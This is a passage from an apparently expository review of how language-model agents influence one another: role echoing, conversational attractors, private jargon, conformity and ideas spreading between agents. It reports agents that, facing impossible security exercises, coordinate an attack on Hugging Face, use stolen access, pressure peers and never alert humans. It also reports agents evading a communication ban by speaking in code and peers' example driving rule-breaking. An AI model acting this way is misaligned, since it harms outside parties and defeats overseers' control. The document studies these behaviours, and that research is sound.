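| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the domain | 15–18% (both Gemini 2.5 models) |
| GPT-4o | 58% cars, 25% hotels, 17% supplies | none |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | none |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | none |

These rates depend on the judge. On one shared sample, GPT-4o found echoing in 28% of conversations, while three other models found it in 38% to 46%. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that their own rates may therefore be too low. Their human check points the other way. The reviewers, who agreed with GPT-4o 91.1% of the time, rejected about 13% of the cases it had flagged and found echoing in about 4% of those it had passed. If those error rates hold for the shared sample, people would have found echoing in

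0.28 × 0.87 + 0.72 × 0.04 ≈ 0.27

or 27% of it, so GPT-4o was probably about right and the other judges too strict.

Reasoning before each reply reduced echoing only a little, from 37.7% of conversations to about 33%, and more reasoning made no further difference (32.7% at low effort, 32.9% at high). The models rarely checked in their reasoning which side they were on. One customer agent, run on OpenAI's o3, correctly reasoned that it should ask for quotes, but then wrote a supplier's proposal offering 100,000 battery cells at $3.20 each. Stricter instructions also had limited success. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed at much the same rate even when its prompt said that it represented only the customer.

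On average, echoing began at the seventh or eighth turn, and most conversations ended before the tenth. Shekkizhar and colleagues take this as a sign that attention to the instructions weakens as a conversation gets longer. But the parties also confirm the deal in the last turns, and both sides use much the same words to do so. After a hotel agent had confirmed one booking, the customer agent replied as if it were the hotel, saying "You are all set, Mr. Smith!" and that it looked forward to welcoming him. Longer negotiations in which the deal is still confirmed only at the end would show whether length or the closing of the deal matters more.

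An agent can echo and still complete its task. About 93% of all conversations ended in a transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among these. They argue that echoing leads to worse deals, which is plausible but not always true. In one of their examples, a seller asked $35,500 for a car without a $500 camera. The buyer then offered to "include" the camera and keep the total at $35,000, and the seller accepted.

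The most effective remedy was to make each agent fill in a field stating its role before it wrote its message. This reduced echoing to 9% in the GPT and Claude models. That figure excludes Gemini, which had the highest rates, so it is not directly comparable with the overall average. Adding reminders of the role to the agent's own past messages backfired, as the customer agent started copying the reminders into its replies to the hotel.

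### Rewriting the history for each speaker

Part of the confusion can come from the software that connects the models. Chat models are trained to write the assistant's part of a conversation with a user. When two of them talk, each should see its own messages under "assistant" and its partner's under "user". If the software keeps a single transcript with fixed labels and gives it to both, one of them will read its partner's words as its own.

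Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, correct this with a method they call egocentric context projection:

1. The software stores each message with the name of whoever wrote it, and no user or assistant labels.
2. Before an agent replies, the software makes a copy of the history for that agent.
3. In the copy, it labels the agent's own messages SELF and the other agent's PARTNER, without changing the wording or order.
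4. The agent replies to this copy, and the software adds the reply to the shared record under the agent's name.

They tested the method on conversations in which a client talks over a problem with someone, pairing GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations. With the ordinary transcript, human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations. In one, a client who had asked for help with financial planning answered the first piece of advice with "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" With relabelled histories, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing.

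A model acting as judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabelled conversations, so the figure of zero depends on the human labels. Luo and Laban write in the main text that people read every relabelled conversation, but in the note to the results they write that people checked only the ones the judge had flagged. If the note is right, the people checking could have missed others. Missed cases would explain little of the fall, though, because the share the judge itself flagged for two copies of GPT-4o mini fell from 76% to 7%.

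Relabelling did less to keep the client's personality stable. At intervals, the researchers asked the client what guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it, and compared its answers with those it gave at the start. Relabelling reduced the drift in most cases, but usually only slightly, and it did not reliably reduce drift in DeepSeek's answers about motivation.

Relabelling takes little work, and anyone who connects two models should do it. But it probably would not have removed the echoing in the sales negotiations. Each agent there already kept its own version of the history, apparently with its own messages under the assistant label, and customer agents still took on the seller's role.

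### Conversations that run down

Two models can also converge on the same words, as some of Kandra and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o did. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) connected two older pretrained models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, without instructions, roles or much else that might keep a conversation going. The first text was a sentence from a source such as Wikipedia, a novel or a scientific paper. Each model then wrote 25 times, reading only the other's latest output, which was at most 50 tokens, and continuing it.

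Of 50 starting sentences, 35 led to repetition within the 25 turns. One conversation began with train stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and ended in a list of local places the speaker likes to visit. The other 15 conversations did not necessarily stay on topic, and some jumped to computer code or columns of numbers.

Neither model had gone through post-training, so a trained habit of agreeing cannot be responsible. Copying is a better explanation (for the induction heads that do it, see "How a model adapts to the other speaker's wording"). The setup made copying especially strong, because a model that receives only 50 repetitive tokens has little to continue except the repetition. A model may fall into repetition without a second model. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model that repeatedly paraphrased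 its own output ended up alternating between two versions.

### Where different models end up

In the study of systems that change over time, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. Ko and Geiping looked for something similar in 20-turn debates, with one speaker supporting a proposal and the other opposing it. The debates covered 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. In the main experiment, seven models first debated copies of themselves (self-play) and then debated one another in 17 mixed pairs.

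They turned each message into an embedding of 384 numbers and subtracted the average for its topic, so the result reflected how a model talked more than what it talked about. They treated the last message of each debate as its endpoint. To test whether each model had its own region of the embedding space, they divided the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of its nearest rival by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08, all above 1, which they interpret as separation.

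A score above 1 proves nothing, however. If W₁ and W₂ are the spreads of the two models' endpoints (the average squared distance from their own centre) and D is the distance between the centres, the score equals

(W₁ + W₂ + D²) / W₁

which can never be less than 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, more than four of the eight models scored. (The eighth was Claude Opus 4.5, which took part only in shorter self-play debates.)

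The researchers measured how well the endpoints clustered, using a standard measure that runs from −1 to 1. Grouping them by model gave 0.07, and grouping them by topic gave −0.03. The first value is small, but random groupings almost never matched it. Repeated debates ended in similar regions, and a similar pattern appeared when neither speaker had a side to defend. Models therefore seem to have characteristic ways of ending a conversation, though their regions overlap more than the word "attractor" suggests.

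To measure influence in mixed pairs, Ko and Geiping compared a model's endpoint with a partner, m, to its endpoint in self-play, s, and to the partner's self-play endpoint, s′:

pull = (m − s) · (s′ − s) / |s′ − s|²

A pull of 0 means the model moved no closer to its partner's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means it reached that endpoint.

| Model | Average pull towards partners | Spread of its self-play endpoints |
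|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Chance inflates these figures. Suppose a model's endpoints vary randomly from run to run, and one self-play debate ends unusually far from the partner's region. The model's debate with the partner will probably end closer to that region, and the formula will count the difference as pull even if the partner had no influence. Ko and Geiping correct for ordinary variation when they measure sideways movement, and the pull needs a similar correction. The spreads in the table are only a rough guide to the problem because they include real differences between topics, but they suggest that the high values for GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron are the least reliable. GPT-4.1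 nano also appeared in only one pair, with GPT-4o mini.

The large pull on Gemini is more convincing because its endpoints varied little. Claude Haiku's resistance is also more convincing, because its endpoints varied a lot and the pull on it was still the lowest. Haiku moved four of its five partners clearly more than they moved it, and its pairing with Qwen was about even.

The influence also showed in the text. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, with remarks like "The conversation was real and constrained," and its partners began to do this more. GPT-4o mini and Qwen made their partners more flattering. Across all debates, agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 to 0.69 on a scale from −1 to 1, and rebuttals became rarer. But the speakers did not always come to share an opinion. Gemini and Qwen tended to move towards neutral positions whichever side they had, while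 Grok stayed strongly supportive.

### Copies of Claude with nothing to do

The best-known case of self-play comes from Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, in more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model, the copies discussed philosophy, then thanked each other at length, and finally exchanged symbols and very few words. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, adds that by about the thirtieth round the copies were writing about cosmic unity, with some Sanskrit and emojis.

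The writer Scott Alexander has suggested that each copy responds to its partner's positive tendencies with slightly stronger ones. In the formula at the start of this section, a and b would both be a little above 1. Two copies have the same tendencies, so neither is likely to hold the other back. The subject may also matter, because two AI models with no task can easily start discussing what they are. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, discussing that subject also drew models away from their usual character.

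Newer Claude models did not end up in spiritual talk in Ko and Geiping's debates, where Haiku tended to comment on the discussion. But these models had a topic and usually a side to defend, so the debates do not show whether the spiritual tendency is gone.

### Private vocabulary

Agents that talk for days can develop their own expressions. In September 2026, the company Emergence AI published a study of this that no outside experts had reviewed. The company ran eight simulated worlds, seven with a single kind of model and one with a mix. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*, a Russian news report based on the full study, each world started with ten agents that managed resources, built tools and voted, and most worlds ran for 16 days. The agents used recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according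 to Gazzetta's *Πράκτορες ΑΙ δημιούργησαν τη δική τους ακατάληπτη γλώσσα σε ψηφιακό κόσμο*.

The agents developed their own phrases without being told to. Claude agents came to call independent reviewers "cold hands", and one said a paper "ate three cold hands" and became more honest each time. Agents run on Mistral's model wrote "ledger remembers who" almost 5,000 times to mean that past actions stay on record.

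Exame reports that in the early days researchers could not interpret about 55% of messages in the Gemini world, 50% in OpenAI's and over 40% in Claude's. The Insider gives lower figures of 40%, 35% and 30%, and explains that other language models, not people, estimated whether a technically trained observer could recover the messages' general meaning. Such an observer would lack the agents' shared history, and might find the private jargon of any small office just as obscure. A fairer test would give people the earlier messages and ask them what the later ones mean.

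New expressions can still be easy to understand. Messages in the Mistral world stayed mostly intelligible despite the endless ledger, and the study warns that shared jargon is not evidence of concealment. Gazzetta reports a more worrying case, in which Claude agents forbidden to communicate with outsiders stopped using the word "contact" and carried on in code. Supporting that claim would require the original messages.

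Controlled experiments could show when such language appears and what it is for. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in groups of agents. A useful experiment would compare groups that have to keep their messages short with groups that don't, since the GPT-5 pairs in Jones and colleagues' naming game had little reason to shorten their descriptions and hardly did.

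### Weighing the explanations

Copying alone can produce loops of repeated text, as it did in the pretrained models. It can also explain why the hotel customer repeated the clerk's confirmation, but not the battery proposal, because the seller had made no such proposal for the customer to copy.

Training better explains role reversals. Developers mostly train assistants to provide a service and seldom to receive one, so a customer agent that loses track of its instructions can revert to the role it was trained for. This explanation fits the clients in Luo and Laban's conversations who began to give advice. The finding that customers echo more than sellers supports it less than it seems to, because Shekkizhar and colleagues deliberately chose sellers that rarely echoed.

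Echoing may be worse when both models have the same training. With ordinary transcripts, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek clients each echoed most when talking to a copy of themselves. But Qwen echoed most with DeepSeek, and the samples were small, so the evidence is weak.

Politeness probably matters more for keeping a deviation going than for starting it. When a seller accepts an offer from its own customer, it fails to make the one correction that could have stopped the deviation. A debater that agrees more with each turn gives its partner less to argue against. Politeness would also explain why copies of Claude moved on to expressing gratitude, but it hardly explains why they then moved on to Sanskrit.

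Conversations drift more easily without a task, because a task keeps bringing in facts and requirements from outside the conversation, such as a price or a search result. But the negotiating agents had clear tasks and scores and still swapped roles, so a task is better at keeping a conversation on its subject than at keeping each speaker in its role.

None of these experiments isolates the feedback loop. A researcher could isolate it by replaying a seller's messages from an earlier, normal negotiation to a new customer agent. The customer would read the same kind of text, but the seller could not respond to the customer's slips. If the customer echoed as often as in a live negotiation, the cause would be the customer and the type of conversation. If it echoed much less, the loop would explain the difference, provided that the recorded replies still made sense as answers.

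## How agents in a group follow their peers

When an agent can see how many others in its group have made each choice, that count can influence it even if nobody gives a reason. In *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (*Science Advances*, August 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested this effect with almost everything else removed. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, "k" or "z". The software picks one agent at a time, shows it a list of the other agents' names and opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds, earns no reward, and isn't told to agree with the others.

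### The pull of the majority

If N₊ of the N agents hold the first opinion and N₋ hold the second, the balance of opinion is

m = (N₊ − N₋) / N

which runs from −1 to 1. An earlier version of the paper, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), gives the curve that links this balance to an agent's choice:

P(first opinion) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the others. Suppose that 30 of 50 agents support "k" and 20 support "z". The majority's lead as a share of the group, m, is then 0.2. With a β of 2, the next agent picks "k" with probability ½ [tanh(2 × 0.2) + 1], or 69%. That is more than the 60% who already support it, so the majority tends to grow. With a β of 1, the probability is 60%, and the majority tends neither to grow nor to shrink. With a β below 1,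 the group stays near an even split.

A growing majority does not guarantee that everyone will agree at the same moment. An agent that sees all the others choose "k" still picks "z" with a probability of about e^(−2β). In a group of N, this produces about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time, which falls to one when

β = ½ ln N

De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold differently. With a β of 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter on average and soon reaches full agreement by chance. A group of 1,000 has about 18 dissenters, who would almost never all conform at once.

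The researchers fitted the curve to ten models. They also ran a group of 50 agents 20 times with each of five models, giving every agent about ten chances to change its opinion. They estimated the largest group that could reach full agreement in a reasonable time.

| Model | Full agreement among 50 agents | Largest group that can agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | in no run | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | in no run | – |
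| Llama 3 70B | not within the time limit | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | – | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | in all 20 runs | about 1,000 |
| Claude 3 Opus | in all 20 runs | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | more than 1,000 |

The results for the largest groups are the least certain. The measured time for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents to agree comes from a single run, and the researchers inferred the limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its β. All ten models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. More capable models could generally agree in larger groups, so current models may manage still larger ones, but this is an extrapolation.

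In ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*, De Marzo says that every model follows the same curve. The earlier version of the paper makes an exception for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities. De Marzo also cautions that the results do not show agents can work together on complex tasks. It therefore means little that some models exceed the limit of 150 to 300 people often given for informal human groups. The agents only read a list and don't have to keep up relationships as people in such groups do.

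For most models, β falls as the group grows, so a 60 to 40 majority influences an agent no more than a 30 to 20 majority, and usually less. An agent that treated each opinion as separate evidence would be influenced more by the larger group, because a lead of 20 would count twice as much as a lead of 10. The models counted items about equally well regardless of list length, so difficulty with long lists does not seem to be the reason.

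Copying could explain part of the effect. If "k" appears 30 times in the context and "z" 20 times, repetition alone might make agents favour "k". But models that were better at general knowledge tests followed the majority more strongly, whereas in Blevins and colleagues' experiment, larger models repeated a partner's words no more than smaller ones did. A direct test would be to show agents the same letters in a list of parcel codes and ask them to choose one. If they chose "k" as often as before, the effect would not depend on the letters being other agents' opinions.

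When De Marzo and colleagues replaced meaningless letters such as "k" and "z" with "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that the curve no longer fitted. Most real choices are also between options that mean something, so an agent's own preference will compete with the group's influence.

### Groups that settle on a wrong answer

*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies that are not yet peer-reviewed. One repeats a 1950s experiment in which people gave obviously wrong answers about the length of a line because everyone before them had. Models that always answered correctly on their own began to give wrong answers when told in the prompt that a group had chosen the wrong line. They conformed more when the group was described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". As in Shapira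 and colleagues' experiments, models seem to weigh a claim by how credible its source appears.

The other study, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), covers 100 pairs of opinions on which models have leanings of their own. It finds that groups can settle on the opinion their members would reject individually, and stay there. A simple way to see how this happens is to add a constant b to the curve for the agent's own leaning:

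P(first opinion) = ½ [tanh(βm + b) + 1]

Suppose that β is 2 and b is −0.3 (invented numbers). In an evenly divided group, an agent picks the first opinion only 35% of the time. Now add stubborn agents that support this opinion whatever the others do. On average, the group settles as follows:

| Composition of the group | Regular agents holding the first opinion |
|---|---|
| 50 regular agents, most of them opposed at the start | 1% |
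| The same 50 with 10 stubborn supporters | 5% |
| The same 50 with 35 stubborn supporters | 96% |
| The same 50 after all 35 have left | 95% |

The agents in the first and last rows have identical leanings and are under no outside pressure, so they differ only in which opinion they see around them. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis. It means that removing the cause of a shift is not enough to reverse it, and someone has to push the group back.

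*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* reports the same pattern in groups of language models. In one example, 35 stubborn agents joined 50 regular ones, and the group kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left. Dolan writes that "a small number" of such agents can do this, but here they made up 41% of the enlarged group. Other questions may need fewer. The agents have no memory, which makes the result clearer but less realistic, since an agent that remembered its reasons for the original opinion might return to it.

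### Why the size of the group matters

In these experiments every agent sees the whole group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) instead studies agents that meet in random pairs. Each agent in a pair chooses one of two words, such as "her" or "his", without seeing the other's choice. Both gain points if the words match and lose a smaller number if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and there is no reward for group-wide agreement.

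Running thousands of models would have been expensive, so the researchers simulated large groups instead. They recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word after every possible set of five meetings, and used these probabilities in the simulations. Small trials with the real models closely matched the simulated results.

They then compared the word an agent prefers before its first meeting with the word on which the group settles, and found three patterns in groups of 24:

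- **Amplified bias.** Agents slightly prefer one word, and the group settles on it more often than their preference alone would suggest.
- **Induced bias.** Agents have no initial preference, but groups still settle on one word more often than the other. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, this happened with "White" and "African", and groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed bias.** The group settles on the word that its members at first avoid. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

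A large group can amplify a slight preference through ordinary statistics, because luck matters less as the group grows. Suppose that each agent's first choice is "A" with a probability of 52%, and that the group then adopts whichever word is ahead. "A" will lead in about 58% of groups of 25, but in more than 99.99% of groups of 10,001.

Standard simulations in which each agent has a fixed preference show only amplification, so they don't explain the other two patterns. A model's preference, however, can change with what it remembers. An agent with an empty memory might choose "straight" slightly more often, but choose "gay" after a few meetings in which the partners disagreed. Each agent makes only one choice with an empty memory, and all its later choices depend on how it reacts to mixed experience. Testing a single model with an empty context would miss this reaction.

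Larger groups were more predictable for every model and pair of words. In the 2025 version, Flint and colleagues report that the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% across four increasing group sizes. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". The outcome also depended on the model. Groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents on "his", although the agents' individual preferences were nearly identical.

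This seems to conflict with De Marzo and colleagues' finding that large groups struggle to agree, but the results probably differ because of what each agent reads. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, an agent in a larger group reads a longer list and follows it less closely. In Flint and colleagues' experiment, an agent remembers five meetings whether the group has 10 members or 10,000, and it earns points for matching. De Marzo and colleagues also swapped the letters at random, so no preference for one option could steer a large group towards it.

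Flint and colleagues call these effects "collective misalignment", meaning only that the group's outcome differs from its members' preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. A company that tests one agent, or even 20, may not learn what 1,000 of them will do. Adding short written reasons to each choice did not remove the effect of group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether reversals also persist.

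### Taking up other agents' language

Agents usually exchange sentences as well as choices. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, September 2026), 50 agents running on Llama 3.2 discussed four policy questions for ten rounds. They rated their opinions from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and gave a short justification. Neutral agents started between −1 and 1 and could move by at most one step per round. Up to ten biased agents always answered 2, but wrote a new justification each time.

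The table shows how far the neutral agents moved towards the biased position on average.

| Topic | No biased agents | Ten biased agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI for safety | 0.02 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.89 | 1.23 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.91 | 1.13 |
| Action on climate change | 0.77 | 1.92 | 1.15 |

On three topics, the agents moved considerably toward "strongly agree" even with no biased agents present. The model may tend to agree, since the biased side was "strongly agree" on every topic, and De Marzo and colleagues' models also tended to choose "yes". After subtracting this movement, a 20% minority still had a large effect. Two biased agents had a much weaker and less consistent effect, and on climate change the neutral agents moved less with them (0.61) than without them.

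Berjawi and colleagues compare these shifts with a classic mathematical model of opinion, in which ten biased agents moved the others by only 0.47. But the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of language, because they set every neutral agent in the classic model to always give half its weight to its original opinion, which prevented it from moving very far.

The researchers also report that neutral agents adopted the biased agents' vocabulary even when their own opinions moved only moderately. This would matter because a report written in one side's terms can influence its next reader, whatever opinion it states. But their evidence is more about meaning than vocabulary. They used embeddings to measure how similar the neutral agents' justifications were to the biased agents', and two texts can score highly because they discuss the same topic, even if they share no distinctive phrases.

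The score also can't be used to tell who adopted whose language, because the biased agents rewrote their justifications every round after the discussion and could have moved towards the neutral ones. Wording could also converge first more easily, since it could change completely while opinions could change by only one step at a time. A stronger test would count how often phrases that only the biased agents used in the first round later appeared in neutral agents' texts, and compare this with discussions without biased agents.

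### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, peer influence among agents contributed to a real attack. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer security exercises. An estimated 30% to 40% of the exercises had no solution of the required kind. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but some discovered that they could leave text for one another on a shared internal system, and they used it as a message board.

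Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

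The shared message board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its exercise was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted over a thousand messages. Many reacted with excitement to finding other agents, and one wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

The attack spread in a similar way. Early on July 11, an agent announced that it had found a way into Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed it. The share of agents active on the board who took part rose from about 20% to over 90%, with 533 active in that period. Hundreds dropped other projects to take part, and new arrivals often joined an existing team with little deliberation.

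This 90% does not measure peer influence alone, because most of the agents on the board had an impossible exercise and were already looking for ways to cheat. They might have tried something similar on their own, although they would have lacked the shared discoveries that made this attack possible. There was no comparison group with the same exercises and abilities but without the messages.

Agents also recruited one another directly. One agent with a large remaining budget sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, 9 had received work from it, directly or through other agents. It appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their runs and persuade them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own results.

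The recruiters appealed to promises and to the common good. One agent agreed to an experiment, reasoning, "We should obey collective," but later tried to postpone it. Another agent told it that its own score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent wrote that its "gut" advised against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" required it to proceed.

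Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could give several reasons. Nearly all (97) wanted information about how their exercises would be scored, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping peers. Agents seldom gave other agents' behaviour as a reason in its own right, but when they did, it could outweigh a rule they had just recalled. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

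Few agents held back. One found files that another agent had apparently planted on Hugging Face, judged this malicious, and decided not to take part. Another kept using stolen access but avoided restarting or deleting the company's machines. None of the agents alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

Agents also used the board to restrain one another. One agent that had gained access to an email account wanted to write to a researcher and ask for private data, but first it asked the board to approve or veto the plan. Another agent replied that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the plan. The agent that objected was not a cautious outsider, since it had found the route into Hugging Face that the attackers used that morning. Such checks depended on somebody answering in time.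 Another agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and took the silence as permission.

Habits of communication spread by example. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever used it. Hours later, a second agent independently had the same idea and asked others to reply there. The practice gradually caught on, and at least one agent wrote that it was copying what it had seen. (For messages that ask their readers to pass them on, see "Ideas and goals that spread from model to model".)

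According to an OpenAI researcher, the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in some situations, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this explanation. They also could not establish whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. They had no access to the internal model, so they could not rerun it with some of the messages removed.

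Wijk and colleagues' evidence is unusually complete but hard to interpret. The roughly 1,300 transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board, but many are millions of words or word pieces long, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had run some of the agents in the attack. They found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the counts of agents' reasons are rough. OpenAI published its own report on the same day, based partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues neither saw that report beforehand nor checked its claims, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

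### Example and argument

Check Point, a computer security company, ran a follow-up experiment that separated the effect of what teammates say from the effect of what they do. When teammates argued directly for breaking a rule, the rate at which the agent broke it fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. When the agent saw teammates change course, the rate rose from 44% to 98%. The agent never named a teammate as a reason for its decision.

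The two starting rates differ, so it is safer to compare each result with its own baseline. The arguments cut the odds of rule-breaking by a factor of two to five, while the example raised them about 60-fold. The second number is imprecise because odds change quickly near 100%. If the true rate were 95%, the increase would be about 24-fold. Check Point is a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that agents are dangerous, and its result needs independent replication.

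There are several plausible reasons why a teammate's example might influence an agent when an argument does not. An argument for breaking a rule draws attention to the rule, resembles the manipulation that developers train models to resist, and gives the agent something specific to refuse. A teammate that breaks the rule without arguing for it makes no request, so the agent may not treat the action as an attempt to influence it.

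An action can also be better evidence than an argument. If several teammates with the same instructions all break a rule, they may know that it no longer applies or that the original plan doesn't work. An agent that still has to argue for breaking the rule shows that the matter is unsettled. On the Bayesian account, actions are also stronger evidence of what kind of agents are in the conversation. If many agents in a transcript have broken the rule, another violation is a likely continuation, much as earlier rude replies make another rude reply likely.

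Copying requires no judgement about evidence, and it would most easily explain why the agent never mentioned its teammates. But the other explanations also fit the omission, because an agent that infers from its teammates' behaviour that a new plan is better may write down only the plan's advantages. Whatever the mechanism, reading an agent's stated reasons would not be enough to detect this kind of influence. Detecting it would require running the same task with and without the teammates' actions.

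Recruiters persuaded some of the Hugging Face agents to sacrifice their own results, so this case does not fit a strict division between example and argument. Those agents had already joined the group and accepted its aims, and some had made a promise. Arguments may work better for holding a member to a shared plan than for persuading an agent to abandon its instructions in the first place. AE Studio's forum instead offered agents a solution in exchange for breaking the rule (see "Whose words a model obeys, and how outsiders exploit it").

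A more informative experiment would vary argument and action separately, with some agents reading only the argument, some seeing only the action, and others getting both or neither. Attributing the same actions to an unrelated program would show whether it matters that a teammate performed them. The experiment could also test whether seeing teammates keep to the rule leads agents to keep to it too. If so, the tendency to follow peers would work as a safeguard.

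Companies that use several agents to check one another's work can have each agent record its decision before it sees any of the others, as juries and scientific reviewers sometimes do. This prevents an early majority from influencing the first round of decisions, although agents built on the same model may still make the same mistake independently.

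## Ideas and goals that spread from model to model

In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents could read the same message board. An idea can also spread without a shared board if every agent that adopts it acts in a way that leads others to adopt it. Persuading an agent is not enough, because the idea stops spreading if that agent never mentions it again.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses "mind virus" to mean any idea or goal that spreads from model to model, whether harmless, such as a love of whales, or harmful, such as a belief that AI should dominate people. The definition covers some prompt injections, which a shared memory copies automatically from agent to agent. The paper studies a different case, in which agents spread an idea through ordinary messages and each new agent has to be persuaded.

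### When an idea keeps spreading

Suppose that each adopter meets k agents that do not yet hold the idea, and that each of them adopts it with probability p. On average, one adopter then produces

R = k × p

new adopters. The idea spreads further with each round if R is above 1, which means that k has to be more than 1/p. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, p was 0.55 for most adopters. Since 1/0.55 is 1.8, two meetings each would be enough. With a p of 0.17, each adopter would need six.

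An idea above this threshold can still die out early through bad luck. If q is the chance that an idea held by a single agent eventually disappears, then

q = (1 − p + pq)ᵏ

because each meeting either fails or creates an adopter whose own line later dies out. With a p of 0.55, q is about 67% for two meetings per adopter and 15% for three.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimates R, the reproduction number used in epidemiology, for unsupported claims passing between agents. The estimate is 0.86 when the agents form a ring and 1.21 in a network where a few agents have very many links. Ideas spread poorly in a ring because each agent has only two neighbours and usually got the idea from one of them.

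But dense connections can also limit an idea's spread, as they did when *Corrupting Ties* (2026) planted a bias in networks of agents running the small model Qwen3-8B. An agent with many neighbours can pass a bias to more agents, but it also receives messages from more agents that do not share it. The bias had far more influence when it started with a central agent than with one at the edge. From the centre, it changed about 27% of the other agents' decisions and 22% of the central agent's own later ones.

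### A team of coding agents

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' first experiment, six agents shared a computer, and five of them worked through a list of programming tasks. The sixth had a system prompt that gave it a belief and an urge to share it, and it could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. An automated search chose the wording of the belief by keeping whatever spread best, so the results apply to messages that are unusually good at spreading.

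The researchers used each agent's memory file, where it kept private notes, to determine whether it had adopted the belief. Before the end, each agent was told that its context was about to be wiped and got one last turn to write down what mattered to it. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the belief, counted as adoption. The test is strict, but it misses any agent that is convinced and writes nothing down.

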